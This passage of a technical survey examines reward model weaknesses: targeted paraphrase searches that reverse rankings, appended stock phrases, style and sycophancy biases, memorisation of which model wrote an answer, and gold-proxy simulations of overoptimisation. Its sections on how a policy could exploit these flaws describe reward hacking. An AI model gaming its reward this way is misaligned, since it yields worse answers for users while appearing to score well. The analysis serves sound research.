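*reWordBench* uses the same transformations for every reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a study from ETH Zürich, instead describes a search for wordings that reverse one particular model's ranking. The researchers calculated which five tokens in each response most influenced the gap between the two responses' scores. GPT-4o then rewrote the text at those positions, under instructions to keep the meaning. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping once the ranking reversed.

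The researchers started only from pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly, and kept only those whose ranking they managed to reverse. Accuracy on the final test cases is therefore zero by construction and does not measure how common the problem is. The success rate of the search is more informative. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B correctly ranked 61.9 per cent of 2,312 pairs from a dataset about harmless behaviour. The search deliberately tried to reverse these correct rankings and succeeded for 41 per cent of them, leaving 59 per cent unchanged.

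Some reversals may also be defensible. In one example, a user says they feel better when drunk. The original reply suggests that the user drinks to cope with stress, and recommends deep breathing. The rewritten reply gives the same advice but opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to for unwinding". A person could reasonably prefer the original.

The study's main tool is the *sparse autoencoder*. Each layer of a reward model represents text as a long list of numbers, and any one number usually helps to represent many different things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts this list into a much longer one, here with 16,384 entries, most of which are zero. Its training minimises

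$$\|H-\hat H\|^2+\lambda\|Z\|_1,$$

where $H$ is the original list, $Z$ is the longer one and $\hat H$ is the attempt to rebuild $H$ from $Z$. The first term penalises lost information, and the second pushes entries of $Z$ towards zero. Ideally each remaining entry, or *feature*, corresponds to one recognisable pattern, such as a warning phrase.

With these features, a simple classifier could distinguish the Skywork model's original pairs from paraphrases that reversed its ranking 94.6 per cent of the time. With the reward model's raw internal numbers, accuracy was 50.9 per cent, about chance. Accuracy with the features fell to 72.5 per cent when Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of rewriting. The test also compared these paraphrases with the original text rather than with paraphrases that preserved the ranking,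 so the classifier may detect rewriting more than instability.

Repairing the rankings was harder. The researchers trained a small correction, based on the features, to add to the Skywork model's score. It restored 81.3 per cent of the rankings they had reversed by appending stock phrases, such as a warning on the better response and an assurance of safety on the worse one, but only 20.5 per cent of those reversed by paraphrasing. On a different reward model, they suppressed the 200 features that rewording raised most. This restored 35.4 per cent of the rankings reversed by paraphrasing, but suppressing 200 features at random restored 34.8 per cent. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* gives good evidence that appended phrases leave a compact trace inside a reward model, while its evidence on paraphrasing points to many small effects that are difficult to isolate.

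### Scores that stay the same when the question disappears

A reward model can also be too insensitive to changes in its input. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, using reward models for mathematics, which learn from labels of right and wrong to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Deleting the question changed the scores less than removing part of the solution, replacing the question with one from another problem, or altering the numbers in the question.

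A small Llama model solved 24.8 per cent of problems on average across four benchmarks. Best-of-n sampling, with a reward model choosing among eight solutions, raised this to 35.2 per cent. Without the question, the reward model still delivered about 70 per cent of the gain, reaching 32.2 per cent. With the wrong question, the result was 24.0 per cent, no better than taking a single solution.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions on internal consistency rather than on whether they follow from the question, but their results support only part of this. A worked solution often repeats the numbers in the question, so a human marker could judge many solutions without seeing the question. A correct solution to one problem is wrong for another, so the scores should change when the question is swapped or its numbers are altered. They do change, which is evidence that these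 models use the question when they have one. The deletion result supports the narrower claim that most of a solution's score comes from its own text. The experiment did not include models trained on human preferences, which may behave differently.

### A benchmark where paraphrase made little difference

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, found that reward models were much more stable. Their benchmark contains 2,830 pairs of responses to questions about subjects such as art and lifestyle. One response in each pair covers the points a particular user cares about, and the other is designed to avoid them. To check that reward models were not relying on surface style, the researchers had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, paraphrase every response. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points.

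Part of the explanation is that these six models had little accuracy to lose. They started at only 60 to 68 per cent, and guessing gives 50. InternLM2-20B appears in both this test and *reWordBench*, which allows a rough comparison. In *reWordBench*, paraphrasing lowered its accuracy from 88 to 80 per cent, as much as replacing 21 per cent of its rankings with random guesses would. The same disruption would lower its starting accuracy of 59.7 per cent on the personalised pairs by about 2 points, but Ma and colleagues measured a rise of 0.3. The low starting point therefore accounts for most of the difference between the two results, though not all of it.

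Average accuracy can also hide reversals. Suppose a reward model ranks 650 of 1,000 pairs correctly, and paraphrasing turns 100 right rankings wrong and 95 wrong ones right. Accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, although almost a fifth of the rankings have changed. Reversals can cancel out more easily when the model starts with many errors. Ma and colleagues report accuracy before and after paraphrasing, which shows that the models did not get worse on average but does not show whether individual preferences stayed the same.

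The content of the pairs probably matters too. In each pair, one personalised response covers points the other leaves out, and paraphrasing keeps that difference. People rated the better responses at about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs and the others at about 1.5. A reward model that detects such a large difference in content can depend less on phrasing. The tests also differ in method, since Wu and colleagues paraphrased the prompts as well as the responses.

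Two of the six models started this test more than six points below their accuracy in the paper's main results. That gap is three times as large as the biggest paraphrase effect, so it is hard to conclude much from shifts of a point or two.

The Skywork model from the ETH Zürich study was also among the six. Untargeted paraphrasing changed its accuracy by 0.8 points, whereas the targeted search reversed 41 per cent of its correct rankings. The datasets differ, but the results suggest that a reward model's accuracy can be fairly steady under untargeted paraphrasing even when a targeted search can reverse many of its correct rankings.

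### Human labels are unstable as well

All these tests assume that people would rank the reworded pair as they ranked the original. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many recorded preferences come from people who have no view on the question or form one on the spot from cues in the context. In their analysis of two RLHF datasets, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifted average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale.

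A reversed majority doesn't show which verdict was right. If five people vote three to two that a response is harmful, removing two of the "harmful" votes reverses the result, so close votes are the easiest to overturn. The claim that the inconsistency is biased in one direction is more troubling, because collecting more labels would not average it out.

Labels also depend on things that the dataset doesn't record. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. For example, someone who thinks a robot never stumbles might prefer that it take the short path along a cliff edge, and a robot that does stumble would then learn from that preference.

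To correct doubtful labels, *RLTHF* (2025) reversed every human label that a model disagreed with, which was 25 per cent of the labels in a set of conversations and 20 per cent in a set of summaries. It then trained policies with direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy's win rate against its starting model rose from 51.0 to 55.7 per cent for conversations but only from 59.4 to 60.2 per cent for summaries, which suggests that many of the reversed summary labels were close calls rather than clear mistakes.

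What counts as failure in a rewording test should depend on how consistent people's rankings are. If people reverse their ranking on one paraphrased pair in ten, a reward model that does so equally often has reproduced their judgement accurately, and only reversals beyond that rate are the model's own error.

### Whether a policy would find the weakness

Rewording tests show that a reward model has a weakness, but they do not show that a policy would exploit it. In each test, a person or a program chose the new wording, whereas a policy can exploit only wordings that it sometimes writes and that raise its score. For example, no policy would raise its score by labelling its own correct code "bad", and few would ever mix Cyrillic letters into English words.

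The targeted attack on the Skywork model is more worrying than the casual paraphrases, because policy training is also a search. But unlike a policy, the attack used the reward model's internal calculations to choose which words to change, and it could lower the better response's score as well as raise the worse one's.

A policy could more plausibly learn to exploit the stock phrases from the same study. It could easily write "This response is helpful and safe" once by chance, and training could then reinforce it. However, the researchers always added a warning to the better response at the same time, so the ranking reversals they found don't show how much the reassuring sentence alone raises the reward.

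## Measurements of how reward models score style

Every answer a policy writes has some length, layout and tone, whereas the policy may never put a Cyrillic letter into an English word. If the reward model overrates a particular length, layout or tone, the policy can gain reward from that error on almost every prompt.

Researchers measure such errors with correlations or with rewritten pairs. A correlation study measures a feature of each response in a large existing set and checks whether the reward rises with it. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and markers for bold text. Longer answers are often more complete, so a correlation between length and reward may only mean that the reward model scores complete answers higher.

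In a counterfactual study, researchers rewrite a response to strengthen one feature, then score both versions with the reward model. The difference in score measures the effect of that feature, provided that nothing else changed. Rewriting usually does change other features, because a language model that lengthens an answer may also correct its grammar. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by rewriting twice. GPT-4o lengthened an answer and then shortened the longer version, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Any polish that GPT-4o adds should then appear in both.

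### Five features, judged by reward models and by people

Bharadwaj and colleagues built 100 pairs of answers to test each of five features: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same Skywork collection of preference data, scored the pairs. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. Judging vagueness required specialist knowledge, so the researchers, who knew what the experiment was about, judged those pairs.

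On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. The reward models chose the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time, while people chose it 33.7 per cent of the time. The reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5 per cent of the time, which is close to chance, while people chose it only 20.9 per cent of the time. Independent choices made at those rates would disagree on about 49 per cent of pairs. The measured disagreement on jargon was over 50 per cent, so the reward models' choices on these pairs carried essentially no information about people's choices.

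The human judgements of length were also unreliable. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. The score for length was 71.9 per cent, which implies that all three people agreed on only about 16 per cent of the pairs. Three coin tosses all match 25 per cent of the time, although people could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity less likely. Such noise would pull people's choices towards an even split, so it can't explain why they chose the longer version so much less often than the reward models did.

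The result was milder for sycophancy, where the reward models chose the more agreeable version slightly less often than people did. Three general-purpose language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

### Is style part of quality?

One could object that this treats good writing as a defect. People who ask for help want an answer they can read, and a list of steps is easier to follow than a paragraph, so a reward model that scores clear formatting higher has learned something true about what people want.

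The objection is right for structure. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5 per cent of the time, people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on only about 15 per cent of pairs. Reporting only the reward models' rate would have made a shared preference look like a severe bias.

The objection does not apply to the results for length and jargon, because there the reward models' preferences differed from people's. The sensible standard is to compare a reward model's preference for a style with people's, using pairs of responses equal in substance, and to count only the excess as error. But as with paraphrasing, a reward model can match people's preferences on average and still make individual errors, for instance by favouring lists as much in condolence letters as in recipes.

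It is also hard to give both versions equal substance. The vagueness pairs differ in substance because GPT-4o was instructed to leave detail out of one version and go deeper in the other. A reward model that scores the vague version higher has failed to reward substance, which is arguably worse than overrating a style. Layout may also have contributed to the preference for vague answers. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague answer is a series of labelled points and the specific answer is continuous prose, and these reward models nearly always favoured structure. The jargon result depends on the audience. GPT-4o was instructed to write for technically proficient readers, but the raters were not recruited for expertise in the subject.

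*BiasReducer* (2026) uses a test set of 1,000 unrewritten response pairs from Chatbot Arena in which style favours one response but people voted for the other. These pairs have no rewriting artefacts, but their responses can differ in substance as well as style.

### How much comes from the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was the preferred one 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4 per cent of the time. A reward model could lower its training loss by learning either pattern. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

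The evidence that training data caused the biases is incomplete. A 54.4 per cent imbalance is slight, and the researchers did not test whether the bias disappeared in a reward model trained on data without it. Length, sycophancy and vagueness had about the same correlation with the training labels as with the raters' choices on the rewritten pairs. Since those raters tended to prefer shorter answers, a simple imbalance in the labels does not explain why the reward models favoured longer ones. The reward models may have learned to treat length as a sign of something else, such as thoroughness, but these measurements cannot confirm that.

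The correction is still made through the training data. The researchers took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs per feature. For vagueness, this gives the reward model many examples in which the vague answer is the rejected one. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

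| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose the version with more of it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

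Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would produce. On structure, the reward models already matched human preference, so training them against lists moved them away from it. Developers who want to use this method should therefore measure human preference first. *RewardExplainer* (2026) reports that the same kind of rewriting improved three reward models on two bias benchmarks.

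### The manner of a particular language model

Lists and jargon are features that a researcher can name in advance. A language model's manner also includes habits that nobody has listed, and a reward model could favour those as well. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured manner without listing its parts, by asking how probable a response is under a given language model $m$:

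$$s_m(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{\mathrm{bytes}(y)}\sum_t \log P_m(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad \Delta s_m(x,y)=s_m(y\mid x)-\operatorname*{median}_{p\neq m}\,s_p(y\mid x).$$

The sum over tokens is the log-probability of the whole response. Dividing it by the number of bytes (about one per letter in English) makes the result comparable between long and short responses, and between models that divide text into tokens differently. A bland sentence is probable under every model, so the second formula subtracts the median for the other models in a panel of ten. Suppose a 400-byte response has a log-probability of −200 under one model, or −0.50 per byte, and the median for the other nine is −0.58. The difference of +0.08 means the text is more typical of that model than of the others.

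Fein and colleagues computed this difference for 4,800 responses that 24 language models wrote to 2,400 real user prompts. They then calculated its Spearman correlation with the scores of five reward models. Spearman correlation compares two rank orders and runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). The table shows six of the ten language models.

| Manner of | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | DeBERTa |
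|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |

All five reward models gave higher scores to text in the style of Qwen2.5-7B, but they did not favour any model family as a whole. The style of Qwen2.5-0.5B correlated negatively with all five reward models' scores, and the three Skywork reward models favoured the style of Llama 3.1 but not that of Llama 2. Reward models also did not reliably favour the style of their own base model. The correlation between Skywork-Qwen-8B's scores and the style of its base, Qwen3-8B, was only 0.06, and the equivalent correlation for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B was −0.05.

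Most of the correlations were small. Their average size, ignoring sign, was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model, which corresponds to about 1 per cent of the variance in reward ranks. The largest correlation, 0.37, corresponds to about 14 per cent. Fein and colleagues still found significant correlations when they used a different correlation coefficient, averaged the panel differently, divided by tokens or characters, or changed which models were in the panel.

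Quality could still explain part of the pattern despite those checks. A correct, coherent answer may be relatively more probable under a capable model than under a weak one, and the panel includes old and very small models. A reward model that scored answers only on quality could therefore correlate positively with Qwen2.5-7B and negatively with Qwen2.5-0.5B. Capability is not the whole explanation, because the manner of the newer Gemma-3-12B had correlations between −0.09 and 0.01. Comparing the correlations with human preferences for the same responses would help separate style from quality.

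The correlations also pool responses to different prompts, whereas best-of-n and GRPO compare responses to the same prompt. Suppose Qwen2.5-7B predicts code unusually well and a reward model gives high scores to answers about code. The pooled correlation would be positive even if sounding like Qwen never raised an answer's score on any given prompt. Fein and colleagues make the same point about length. An earlier correction for length bias cut the average pooled correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037, but among answers to the same prompt the correlation was still 0.116, slightly above the uncorrected 0.10. Their style correlations would also need to be computed within prompts to determine how much reward a policy would gain by changing its style.

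### Removing a bias inside the reward model

The same five reward models had other biases that are easier to interpret, because Fein and colleagues knew which answer was right. In one test, they had a language model pad correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. DeBERTa, a reward model from 2023, preferred the correct solution to a wrong one 49.5 per cent of the time when the correct one was concise and 83.7 per cent when it was padded. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the rate fell from 81.2 to 56.2 per cent with padding. The developers of the newer models had curated their data to remove a preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected.

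Adding the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer also lowered the rate at which it beat a wrong one by 22.6 points on average. The position of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions affected every reward model's accuracy. In a test of sycophancy, the reward models agreed with a user's wrong answer between 24 and 63 per cent of the time on questions they answered correctly without the suggestion.

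Fein and colleagues propose a repair called mechanistic reward shaping, which requires no retraining. The researchers take the reward model's internal numbers just before the final layer, $h$, average them over examples with a feature, such as hedged answers, and subtract the average over examples without it. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that stands for the feature. They then remove that direction from each new response:

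$$h' = h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p,$$

where α is normally 1. If $h$ is (3, 4) and $p$ is (1, 0), then $h'$ is (0, 4). When the final layer is a simple weighted sum with weights $w$, the reward changes by exactly $-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p)$. A response therefore loses whatever it was gaining or losing through that direction, including any useful information that shares it.

This mostly worked for length, hedging and position. The padding penalty of AllenAI-Llama-8B shrank from 25 points to about 6, and the average penalty for hedging fell to roughly zero. Removing several directions at once lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The answers a user would see improved only slightly. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, the length repair raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8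 per cent. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved by 3.6 points, while no other reward model changed by more than 0.2.

The repair did not fix sycophancy. Before the repair, when AllenAI-Llama-8B got a mathematics question wrong on its own, a correct suggestion from the user led it to the right answer 96 per cent of the time. Afterwards, this fell to 28 per cent. On questions the model could answer, its agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76 to 89 per cent. The repair could not distinguish cases where agreeing with the user was right from cases where it was wrong.

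Fein and colleagues place bias towards the style of particular models in the same group of resistant biases, and argue that a single linear correction cannot remove it. As part of their evidence, they tested how well a linear classifier could detect each bias in the reward model's internal numbers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores were 0.84 to 1.00 for length but only 0.66 to 0.85 for style. After one direction was removed, the style scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.62, no higher overall than the length scores after the same step. The test therefore supports the claim that a linear classifier captures style poorly even before any correction, but gives little support to the stronger claim that style survives the removal of a direction. Fein and colleagues also warn that correcting one bias can redirect training towards another, since the features that reward models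 misuse tend to occur together.

### Reward models that learn who wrote the answer

Correlations in finished reward models do not reveal where a taste for one model's manner comes from. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked at the learning itself. They trained 25 small reward models on different subsets of the same data, so that every preference pair was in the training set of 20 and absent from that of the other five. For each pair they computed

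$$\text{memorisation}=\mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w\succ y_l)\mid\text{pair in training}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w\succ y_l)\mid\text{pair held out}\big].$$

A pair's memorisation is 0.5 if reward models trained on it give the human choice an average probability of 0.9 and reward models not trained on it give an average of 0.4. A high value means that the reward models could get the pair right only by learning it individually. The researchers then used a regression to find which features of the pairs were associated with high memorisation.

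In PRISM, where people compared answers from 21 language models, the strongest predictor was which models had written the two answers. The reward models never received the names, so they must have inferred them from the text. The researchers split the data by person, so every held-out pair came from someone whose preferences were new to the reward model. When the person had preferred an answer from a model that usually lost, performance dropped substantially on held-out pairs but only moderately on training pairs. The reward models had evidently learned which models tend to win and then memorised the exceptions. Similarly, they favoured longer answers for unfamiliar people and memorised cases in which someone had preferred a short one.

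A second dataset, Community Alignment, contains answers from only one language model, so reward models cannot use differences between language models as a clue. On this dataset, the reward models memorised preferences from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these people and the other participants in their English or choice of topics, but unlike the others, nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The reward models had probably picked up some trace of how the researchers gathered the data, though nobody has identified it.

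These are associations, as Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge, and the features together explained only 39 per cent of the variation in memorisation in PRISM. The reward models had 1 billion parameters, and a smaller run with 3 billion gave similar results. All of them were trained for three passes through the data, although one pass gave the best accuracy, and the extra passes probably increased memorisation. The test used new people but the same language models as the training data, so it does not show how a reward model would score a style absent from that data.

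### How a familiar manner could earn reward

Suppose that people compare answers from models A and B and prefer A's 80 per cent of the time because A gets more facts right. A reward model that scores only phrasing can still predict 80 per cent of these choices correctly by favouring A's phrasing. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it fits the choices best when it scores A's phrasing log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, points above B's. During RLHF, the policy can gain the same 1.39 points by adopting A's phrasing, but gains nothing by getting more facts right. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.25, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A's phrasing against B's by $4^4$, or 256.

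A real reward model will usually learn something about the facts too, which reduces the bonus for phrasing. Removing the bonus requires preference pairs that separate phrasing from accuracy, such as two answers from A, only one of which is correct.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) offers some evidence that the shortcut is available. In preference data with responses from two models, a simple classifier could tell the models' responses apart using stylistic features alone. That work used direct preference optimisation rather than a separate reward model, so it does not show that a reward model would use these features, though the results on PRISM suggest that reward models do.

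One proposed safeguard is to check whether a reward model ranks language models as people do. *CHARM* (2025) compares how often a reward model prefers one language model's answers to another's with the win rates implied by human votes on Chatbot Arena. The reward models of Verhoeven and colleagues did well on a related measure, as their ranking of the 21 language models in PRISM had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85 with people's. But if people prefer language model A to language model B, a reward model that relied entirely on A's phrasing would also pass this test, since it would rank A above B. It would fail only on answers that combine A's phrasing with B's mistakes, and a policy can start to write those as soon as training rewards the phrasing.

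## Simulations in which the true reward is known

Testing whether training against a reward model eventually makes responses worse requires judging responses from many stages of training. Human judges are expensive to use for this because they often disagree and the differences between stages can be small. Researchers therefore replace them with a *gold reward model*, a large reward model whose score is defined as the true reward.

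The policy writes pairs of responses, and the gold model labels the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from these labels. The researchers then train the policy to raise the proxy's score, or use best-of-n to select the responses the proxy scores highest. They also score the responses with the gold model, which plays no part in this optimisation. If the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is overoptimising.

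Gao and colleagues introduced this design in 2022. Their gold model was InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers held out a tenth for testing. The labels contained no noise, because the response with the higher gold score was always marked as preferred. The researchers then shifted the scores so that the untrained policy averaged zero.

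### A score that rises and then falls

In one example, a policy with 1.2 billion parameters answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a proxy with 12 million parameters picked the best of n answers.

| n | Answer picked by the proxy | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
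| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score can only rise with n, but the gold score jumps about. Averaged over many questions, the gold score follows a smooth curve. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues fitted

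$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score. The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down.

The best-of-n curve with invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25 peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta=2$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta=1$. The KL divergence of best-of-n is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so each value of $d$ corresponds to a number of samples.

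| n | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| about 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

With these coefficients, best-of-16 gets 90 per cent of the largest possible gain. Going somewhat past the peak reduces the gain only slightly, because $d$ grows very slowly with $n$. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can keep moving the policy for as long as the developer runs it. Its gain peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

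Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. The formula then predicted the gold scores well in experiments up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a close fit to results they had already seen. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it probably fails near the start of training. The proxy scores didn't follow any formula they tried.

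Of the two methods, reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence to reach the same gold score, so a given KL divergence does not represent the same amount of optimisation under both. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

An obviously flawed proxy produces the same rise and fall in the gold score. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes PPO training that rewarded only response length. The gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily, while the length reward kept rising. Longer answers were better up to a point, so length would have looked like a sensible reward from the early results alone.

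### Model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies gave better results. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy size, while β shrank as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues interpret the smaller β as greater robustness on unfamiliar text. In the best-of-n example, halving β to 0.125 doubles the largest gain to 2, but reaching it would take about 24 million samples.

More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size barely beat guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Four passes through the same 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684, hardly better than the 0.686 from a single pass, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

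Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy's errors noticeably sooner. It started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The comparison is weak evidence about what a much more capable policy would do, because it covered only two sizes, both small by later standards.

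Their result for the KL penalty is more surprising. They set the penalty to zero in most of their PPO experiments. When they added one, the policy stopped moving away from its starting point sooner, but its gold score at any given KL divergence was no higher than without the penalty. In these experiments, the penalty therefore acted like early stopping. It can still prevent damage by keeping the policy from going past the point where the gold score peaks.

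The proxy score, by contrast, was higher with the penalty at the same KL divergence. A developer who tracked only that score would have seen an improvement that did not appear in the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings, so it does not show that a KL penalty is always equivalent to early stopping.

### How much optimisation the data can support

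Gao and colleagues could not find an equally clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026, based on their upper bound of $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}}$ on the gain in quality. This bound is the lower of two limits, one set by the KL divergence $K$ and the other by the data.

The KL limit starts from the fact that a policy close to the reference policy can't have a very different average reward. For normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, a standard inequality from information theory gives

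$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}\qquad\text{for every } t>0.$$

The limit is tightest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For example, with σ = 1 and K = 2, $t$ is 2 and the gain cannot exceed 2.

The data limit follows from the number of responses that the comparisons can cover. $M$ comparisons contain at most $2M$ different responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of those are candidate answers to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of these candidates. The expected maximum of $2pM$ normal draws grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons gets within a constant factor of this limit, so the formula has the right growth rate.

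The ceiling levels off as $K$ grows but never falls, so it can explain why the gold score stops improving but not why it later declines. The decline depends on the errors of the particular proxy.

To test the role of data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model built on Llama and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters built on Qwen3. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding new prompts each time. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 other prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached for any n.

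For the smallest proxy, the formula $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for a formula based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 per cent for one based on $M$. Under the fitted $\sqrt{\log M}$ formula, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to about 10,000 gives half the improvement of increasing it from 600 to 300,000.

The evidence for the square root is weaker. Plain $\log M$ accounted for 99.0 per cent in the same test, and the two formulas are nearly linear functions of each other over this range. The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fit fell to around 95 or 96 per cent, and $\log M$ was slightly ahead for the smallest proxy. The evidence that returns diminish roughly logarithmically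 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

The experiment also leaves a key part of the theory untested. With n capped at 8,192, the KL divergence of best-of-n never exceeded about 8. If $p$ were 1, the data limit would pass that value at roughly 1,500 comparisons, and further data would not raise the ceiling. The ceiling can explain continued growth up to 300,000 comparisons only if $p$ is about half a per cent or less, and Aouad and colleagues do not estimate $p$. Instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning, they reweighted the sampled responses by the exponential formula, which leaves out whatever errors real training adds.

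### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

If the trouble comes from optimising against a flawed reward model, a natural idea is to do without one, as direct preference optimisation (DPO) does. DPO and similar direct alignment methods rearrange the formula for the ideal policy so that the policy's own probabilities define a reward:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

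Here β is again the weight of the KL penalty. The extra term cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses to the same prompt, so ordinary training on the labels adjusts the policy directly.

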